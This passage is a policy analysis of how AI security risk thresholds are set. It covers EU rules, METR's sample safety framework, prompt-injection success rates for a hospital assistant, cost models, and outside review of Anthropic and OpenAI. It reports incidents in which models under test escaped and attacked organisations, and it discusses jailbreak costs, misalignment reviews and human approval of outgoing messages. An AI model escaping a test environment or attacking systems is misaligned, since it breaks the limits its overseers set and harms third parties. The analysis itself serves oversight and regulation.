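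The draft follows much the same order as the hospital's threat model for its phishing filter. The provider describes the system's assets and circumstances, identifies weaknesses and threats, decides which risks matter, chooses measures and tests them. The draft has clauses on red-teaming and on what testers should assume an attacker knows. It also covers more than the small image changes that Gilmer and colleagues thought real attackers rarely needed. Although it defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change, it defines evasion as any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

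The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but it probably contains few thresholds. The clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, and a single document for every high-risk system, from exam marking to border checks, could hardly set one attack success rate for all of them. According to the introduction, nobody can eliminate every risk, and a provider may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

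No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys. It gives the late standards as one reason. If the cybersecurity standard appears on time, providers of triage software will have just under eleven months to apply it.

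### The procedure for the most capable models

Developers of general-purpose models already have legal duties, and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign any of the code.

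That chapter explicitly requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk. In the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they promise to specify their criteria, determine whether the risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, is a sample of the document each company needs. It sets out the following steps.

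1. Identify the risks. Four are always on the list: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people.
2. Build scenarios for each risk, such as a ransomware gang that uses a model to choose and attack many victims at once, and estimate how likely and how harmful they are.
3. Define measurable tiers of capability, at least one of them beyond what the company's models can do today, and the measures each tier requires.
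4. Decide what is acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin allows for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, for improvements after testing, and for attackers who get around the safeguards.
5. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. If the model is already on sale, restrict or withdraw it as necessary.
6. Reopen the decision when the model or its uses change materially. In METR's revision of November 2025, the company also repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

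For model weights, the Code requires an "adequate" level of protection. Each company sets a security goal that names the attackers its measures should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. A model is exempt if a more capable one is free to download. The Code doesn't fix a level on RAND's scale, but METR's example uses SL3, which should stop crime syndicates and most insiders.

### One entry, worked through

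The entry below takes its tier and required measures from METR's example. The test results, the size of the margin and the decision are invented.

| Part | Entry for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Tier | The model solves half of a set of hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours |
| Evidence | It solves 12 of 40 such challenges, or 30% |
| Margin for chance | With 95% confidence, its true rate is below about 44% |
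| Margin for later improvement | 10 points, because better tools raised an earlier model's score by that much after release |
| Result | Up to 54%, so the company treats the model as having reached the tier |
| Required measures | SL3 security for the weights, identity checks for advanced hacking help, monitoring for criminal use, training to refuse, and filters |
| Decision | Delay the release until the identity checks work, then let a weaker model answer hacking questions from unverified users |
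| What reopens it | New abilities or tools, a serious incident, or six months |

If the company had ignored the margin and used the raw score of 30%, it would have released the model without identity checks. The calculation assumes that the 40 challenges are a fair sample of the hacking tasks that matter, and the company cannot check that judgement with arithmetic.

METR's example requires SL3 before the company develops a model that reaches the tier, so a company that learns only in its final test that it needs SL3 has already broken its own rule. The example therefore also calls for forecasts of when models will reach the next tier, and for quick tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles.

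A bigger weakness is that the tier describes the model's capabilities, not the risk that remains once the measures are in place. The example asks only for "best-effort" refusal training and filters against cyberattacks, a requirement that hardly any company could fail. Its tier for chemical and biological weapons is stricter, because the company must verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming find no universal jailbreak. METR does quote a limit on risk from another framework, a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. But to show that it met this limit, a company would need the same uncertain estimates of attackers' numbers and persistence that Clymer and colleagues' safety case relies on.

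METR warns that the measures listed in its example may be too weak for their tiers. In the November revision, it adds that it does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### Required practices without a risk level

ETSI EN 304 223, a European baseline standard for AI security, instead lists practices that an organisation must follow and sets no level of residual risk. The standard grew out of the voluntary *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which was the basis for an earlier ETSI specification, according to Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. Under the UK code, an AI system should get only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and somebody should assess the risk of granting them. Organisations should also check whether outside suppliers follow the code.

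Suppose an auditor inspects a hospital's browser agent. Under the baseline approach, the auditor can list the agent's permissions, ask why it needs each one, and look for the risk assessment. A second auditor would probably reach the same findings. But neither would learn how often an attacker can hijack the agent, and a hospital could follow every practice and still run an agent against which most injections succeed.

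| Approach | What an auditor can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 with the draft standard | Whether the provider identified the relevant attacks, tested against them and kept records | Whether the result is "appropriate" |
| Code of Practice | Whether the company set its tiers in advance, ran the tests, applied its margin and obeyed the outcome | Whether the tiers, margin and measures keep risk acceptable |
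| ETSI EN 304 223 | Whether each practice is in place | How much risk is left |

The baseline suits a hospital with a small security team because it doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed. Following the Code takes a company much more work, but it produces a prediction of what the company would do at a given test score, which an auditor can hold the company to.

### Who sets the thresholds, and how long they last

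Critics of the European approach object that companies choose their own thresholds. A company can set a risk tier just above the level its latest model reaches, or name only the attackers that are easy to stop. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims such as test results and the computing power used.

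Anthropic settled what "robust" meant for Claude Opus 4 only when it released the model. The Code at least makes signatories define a tier before their models reach it, so regulators can compare a company's later decision with its earlier commitment if they have enough staff. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the 140 people at the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, worked on AI safety.

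Paperwork can also take the place of testing. The draft cybersecurity standard has seven clauses on documentation, and a company can keep thorough records of a weak test. Both the draft and the Code do require tests, however, and METR's example normally brings in independent evaluators, except when a model is about as safe as an existing "reference" model. Any model on sale before 10 July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no reason to think it dangerous, even if nobody assessed it under the Code.

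The usual argument against putting numbers in law is that they quickly become outdated, and METR's example supports it. Its hacking tier dates from August 2025, and leading models such as Fable 5 have almost certainly passed it since. Changing a figure in the Act would take new legislation. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) avoids this problem by requiring a tier that the company's models have not yet reached. Its signatories also accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk.

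But this is a reason to revise numerical limits rather than omit them. The FIDO Alliance regrades attacks on face recognition over time, yet makers still have a fixed limit to meet. Providers of high-risk systems have no comparable limit.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, access models to evaluate them, order a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

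The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One required more than 30 companies to explain their training data and how they comply with copyright law, and the other put questions about safety to developers of some of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital reports that the AI Office asked these developers for evidence of how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations.

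On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, after incidents that companies had disclosed over the summer. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That is a problem for the last step of the Code's procedure, because a company can't reopen a decision over an incident it hasn't noticed. Uuk reports that the new questions also cover how the two companies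 have since changed their risk assessments and security.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information.

Any case may depend on whether the Act applies to models that are still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. OpenAI and Anthropic promised more when they signed the Code, because its acceptance decision covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it. If the lawyers are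 right, the AI Office may be unable to enforce that promise during testing, when these agents escaped.

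## What the cases share, where they differ, and how a threshold can be set

Of the nine cases, only face recognition has a numerical pass mark that several independent bodies apply.

| Case | Attacker assumed | Measure | Threshold | Who decides | Cost to legitimate users | What reopened the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Knows the classifier, changes each colour value by at most 8/255 | Robust accuracy | None; the best model scores 73.71% | Each deployer | Lower accuracy on unaltered images | Adaptive attacks on published defences |
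| Face recognition | Has a photograph, mask or video of the victim | Attack accept rate | Usually 7% | FIDO Alliance, Google, NIST | Up to 10% of genuine attempts rejected | Deepfakes and injected video |
| VaultGemma | Has the weights and every other record | ε | 2 for each sequence | Google | Answers about five years behind | Nothing so far |
| Browser agents | Writes something the agent will read | Attack success rate | No public figure; Anthropic judged 11.2% too high for general release | The developer | Blocked sites, requests for confirmation | New safeguards and new attacks |
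| Model weights | Anyone from an amateur to a leading state | Security level | For Anthropic, protection against non-state attackers | The developer | Slower research | Anthropic's new policy of February 2026 |
| Biological weapons | Has a technical degree and needs help for weeks | Resistance to universal jailbreaks | "Significant obstacles" | Anthropic | Refusals of legitimate biology questions | A gap in the classifiers |
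| Price of a jailbreak | Combines 67 public techniques | Average cost of a universal jailbreak | No universal jailbreak in the search | FAR.AI, without power to enforce it | Not measured | Nothing so far |
| Claude Fable 5 | Wants help with a cyberattack | Capability gain | None at the time | US Commerce Department | Nearly three weeks without the model, then more false positives | One narrow bypass |
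| European law | Each company chooses | Each company chooses | "Appropriate" or "acceptable" | The company, then the AI Office | No fixed limit | Incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 |

### Where people agree on a number

Face recognition probably has an agreed figure because laboratories can list the likely fakes and because each successful fake does limited harm. Neither is true of safeguards against biological weapons, since attackers invent new jailbreaks and a single success could kill a great many people.

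The VaultGemma case suggests that setting a threshold requires knowing how much harm an attack would do, as well as which attacks are possible. Its proof covers every possible attack, yet practitioners still disagree about ε, because the harm from a leak depends on whether the record is a forum post or an HIV diagnosis. Researchers who test image classifiers share an attack, a limit on the attacker and a set of test images, but nobody has said how much harm it does to mistake a lorry for a ship, so their leaderboard ranks models without a pass mark.

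Nine cases cannot establish a rule, and demand is another plausible explanation. Phone makers wanted a certificate they could show to banks, while until recently hardly anybody demanded one from an AI developer. European law will partly test this explanation, because it creates demand for criteria without reducing the losses. If companies and standards bodies converge on figures over the next few years, demand mattered more than the two conditions suggest.

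A strict threshold inconveniences legitimate users. Dario Amodei, in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that missing very few dangerous biology requests means wrongly blocking a significant number of harmless ones. Biologists joke about Anthropic's classifiers, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. A threshold also works only while the security measure is running. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past rating of chemical and biological risk upward.

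### Four rules and one assistant

Where no agreed number exists, a deployer could set a threshold by one of four rules:

- Keep the expected loss within a tolerance.
- Make an attack cost more than the attacker gains from it.
- Add no risk beyond that of the available alternatives.
- Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Suppose the hospital's finance office wants an assistant that reads invoices and letters from suppliers, consults the hospital's records and answers by email. Any of these documents may contain hidden instructions. The office expects five attacks a month, of which 2% succeed, at a cost of $200,000 each. (These figures, like the others for the assistant, are invented.) The expected loss is

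5 × 12 × 0.02 × $200,000 = $240,000 a year

If the hospital tolerates $300,000 a year, the assistant passes the first rule. The hospital can also turn that tolerance into an acceptance criterion. Sixty attacks a year would cost $12 million if they all succeeded, so the success rate can be at most $300,000 / $12,000,000, or 2.5%. By the rule of three, a red team would need about 120 independent attacks with no successes to support that figure.

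The result is only as reliable as the 2% success rate it uses. If attackers study the assistant and half their attempts succeed, the expected loss is $6 million. Such a jump is realistic, since adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96% against one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The number of attacks may also rise once people learn that they work.

### How much to spend on protection

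The best-known answer to how much a company should spend comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds without further protection, *L* the loss if attacks always succeeded, and *z* the amount spent. Spending reduces the chance of success to *S*(*z*, *v*), and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The company should choose *z* to maximise

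[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

which means spending until the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb worked out the answer for two broad families of formulas for *S*. In both, the best amount is always less than *vL*/e, or about 37% of the expected loss without extra protection. For the assistant, *vL* is $240,000 and the ceiling is about $88,000. (Gordon and Loeb consider a single possible attack. Using the expected number of attacks instead leaves the arithmetic unchanged.)

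The limit is easiest to derive from a third formula, *S* = *v*e^(−*αz*), in which each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. The best amount to spend is then ln(*αvL*)/*α*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *αvL*, and it never exceeds 1/e.

| Cost of halving the success rate | Best amount to spend | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
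| $30,000 | $74,000 | $43,000 |
| $61,000 | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| $120,000 | $57,000 | $173,000 |

The hospital should spend little if protection is cheap, because it doesn't need to spend more, or if protection is so expensive that much of it isn't worth buying. If a halving costs more than about $166,000, the hospital should spend nothing. The ceiling cannot serve as a threshold for deployment, because the hospital can follow the model exactly and still expect to lose $173,000 a year (last column, bottom row). The hospital has to decide separately whether that loss is acceptable.

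The 37% limit also depends on the choice of formula. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for every formula that fits their assumptions, and Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not. In one counterexample the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss, or close to 100% if the assumptions are relaxed slightly. These counterexamples start from threats that enough money can remove entirely. If the hospital could stop every attack on the assistant with a single $200,000 purchase, it should do so, even at 83% of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a practical guide to the model, acknowledges exceptions but notes that mathematicians have extended the limit to many other formulas.

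The model covers a single period in which the company can influence only its own vulnerability. Maryland Smith Research (2026) recommends updating the inputs as new information arrives. For the assistant, updating an input from 2% to 50% raises the ceiling from $88,000 to $2.2 million, but the hospital may learn of the change only from its losses.

More spending may not help at that point. In the second of Gordon and Loeb's families, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the optimal spending falls back to zero. In their numerical example, with a potential loss of $400,000, this happens once attacks succeed more than about 70% of the time. An assistant that attackers can nearly always hijack may be in the same position. If so, the sensible response is to limit what it can do or not to use it. The model includes neither option.

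### Losses too large to average

Gordon and Loeb say that their model does not cover catastrophic losses or the protection of national assets. They assume a risk-neutral company, one that cares only about the average outcome. Such a company is indifferent between losing $1 million every year and a one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing $10 billion, although the second could destroy it.

The Gordon–Loeb model also counts only the company's own loss. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion releases a machine-learning system that has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of contributing to a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm to the world is $10 million a year. But the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year, and the Gordon–Loeb ceiling on its spending is $37,000.

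Counting everybody's losses would correct the second problem but not the first. Carfora and Orlando conclude in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics* that maximising the expected net benefit is not enough for a sound decision, and that companies should also examine worst cases. A developer could cover both by setting one limit on the average yearly loss and another on the probability of a disaster. The limit on disasters would need its own evidence, and there is hardly any for biological weapons.

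### Making an attack unprofitable

Willemson points out that Gordon and Loeb's model ignores another effect of security spending, which is that it can make attacks more expensive. The second rule relies on this effect. An attack loses money if

*p* × *g* < *c* + *C*/*n*

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *g* the attacker's gain from a success, *c* the cost of an attempt, *C* the cost of developing the attack and *n* the number of attempts it is good for.

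Suppose a thief keeps $50,000 of the $200,000 that the hospital loses. At a 2% success rate, each attempt earns the thief $1,000 on average. If an email costs $1 to send and developing the attack costs $14,200, which is FAR.AI's price for jailbreaking the strongest models, the thief makes a profit after 15 attempts. The hospital alone receives 60 attempts a year. If the success rate fell to 0.02%, the thief would need about 1,600 attempts, which is still not many for someone who can email every hospital in the country.

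Under this rule, the hospital doesn't need to know how many attackers there are, because none of them would find an attack worth trying. But the rule works only against people who want money and know what their attacks cost, so it is of little use against a terrorist group. Protection of model weights against state theft falls far short of the rule, since an operation costing up to $10 million could take a model that cost far more to train. Willemson also leaves open how much a defender's spending raises an attacker's costs, and without knowing that, a company can't tell how much the rule requires it to spend.

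### Comparing with what is already available

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a dangerous capability only if, among other conditions, the risk is "net new". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as the adjustment doesn't raise the overall risk.

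The comparison makes sense for the hospital's assistant because the hospital bears the losses either way and can choose between them. Staff who read invoices themselves also fall for fraud. If fraud costs the hospital $200,000 a year with staff reading the invoices and would cost $240,000 with the assistant, the assistant adds $40,000 in losses, which the hospital can weigh against the salaries it saves.

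Testing how much risk a model adds works less well between competitors. If four companies have models that would all give an attacker the same dangerous help, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the attacker would use one of the other three. All four pass the test, although withdrawing all four would remove the danger. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly addresses this. As Mowshowitz describes it, the company's risk reports should be candid about a model's absolute risk even when the model adds little to the risk from its competitors. However, reporting a risk doesn't oblige anybody to reduce it.

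### What is reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court case, this has meant that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The draft European cybersecurity standard applies the idea more loosely by letting providers replace techniques that are not reasonably attainable.

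The rule requires more spending than Gordon and Loeb's model does. The company in their model stops when the next dollar prevents only a dollar of loss. Suppose the hospital has to continue until the next dollar prevents only 33 cents of loss. If each additional $61,000 halves the attack's success rate, the hospital's spending rises from $88,000 to $185,000 and its remaining expected loss falls from $88,000 to $29,000. The hospital doesn't need to estimate what competitors do or what attackers want, but somebody has to decide how large a disproportion counts as "gross".

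The rule's main fault is that it sets no upper limit on the remaining risk. If no affordable measure protects the assistant, the hospital has done everything practicable and may use it anyway. The rule works best together with a tolerance. The hospital refuses any assistant whose expected loss is above $300,000, and keeps improving one below that figure as long as the cost is proportionate. For catastrophic risks, the tolerance would have to limit the probability of the disaster itself.

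### Approving what leaves the hospital

The finance office could also require a member of staff to approve every message the assistant sends outside. Assume that an attack does harm only if such a message gets out, for example with patient records or a changed bank account number. The hospital can then plan for the worst case, in which attackers hijack the assistant every time and 60 malicious messages a year reach the approver. The expected loss stays within $240,000 if the approver misses no more than 2% of them, or 1.2 a year on average.

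The acceptance criterion therefore limits how often staff approve a malicious message rather than how often attackers hijack the assistant, so the rise in hijackings from 2% to 50% no longer matters. By the rule of three, a red team can support the 2% limit by planting about 150 malicious messages, provided that staff catch them all.

Attackers will adapt to the approver as well, perhaps by attaching one extra record to an ordinary reply. The greater danger may be that the approver gets bored and stops reading after approving hundreds of harmless messages in a row. If the assistant sends 50,000 messages a year (200 a day for 250 days) and 60 are malicious, only about one in 830 is malicious. This low rate also makes it hard to test the approver realistically. Planting 150 test messages at that rate would take two and a half years, and planting them faster would keep the approver unusually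 alert.

At 30 seconds a message, approval takes about 420 hours a year, or $17,000 at $40 an hour. The hospital could reduce the work and the boredom by requiring approval only when a message contains patient data or bank details, or goes to a new address. Ordinary software must select these messages and show the approver the true recipient and attachments, because a hijacked assistant might misreport them. The software must also cover every other way the assistant could send information out, such as calendar invitations and web links. For the office, the main drawback of these controls is delayed replies.

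### Who should judge

The hospital would bear most of the loss from a bad payment, so its chief executive can reasonably decide how much to risk. But a developer that accepts a small chance of catastrophe makes that decision for the people who would bear the loss, without asking them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is low. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The previous report rated the risk from misalignment "very low", according to ai.rud.is.

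METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence. A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale.

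Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

Giving reviewers more access can lead to sharper disagreement. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic redacted much of a related METR report on the pace of its research. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted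 that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help others go faster.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. An accountant with such social ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because better evidence doesn't help if the company is free to ignore it. The objection about independence has some force, but METR did publish conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic.

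In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works with METR but was giving a personal view, argues that the problem starts earlier, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator. Shared standards could come later. This fits the history of face recognition, where laboratories could describe and reproduce a paper mask before anyone set a pass mark for it.

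Outside judgement matters even more when the attacker is the developer's own model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under test attacked another company. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI later held back a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not yet meet its safety standards. Holding the model back had a commercial cost, which makes the standards more credible. But OpenAI wrote them, and the bodies that may review its decisions are an internal advisory group and a committee of its own foundation's board.

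In November OpenAI let in assessors from four outside organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of them appear free to talk to staff. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects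 to deepen the arrangement.

None of these assessors can stop a release. The US Commerce Department could stop Fable 5, but it had published no criterion for doing so. The European AI Office comes closest to having both the power and a published criterion, since it can demand evidence and restrict a model under a public code. But the thresholds it can hold a company to are largely those the company chose.
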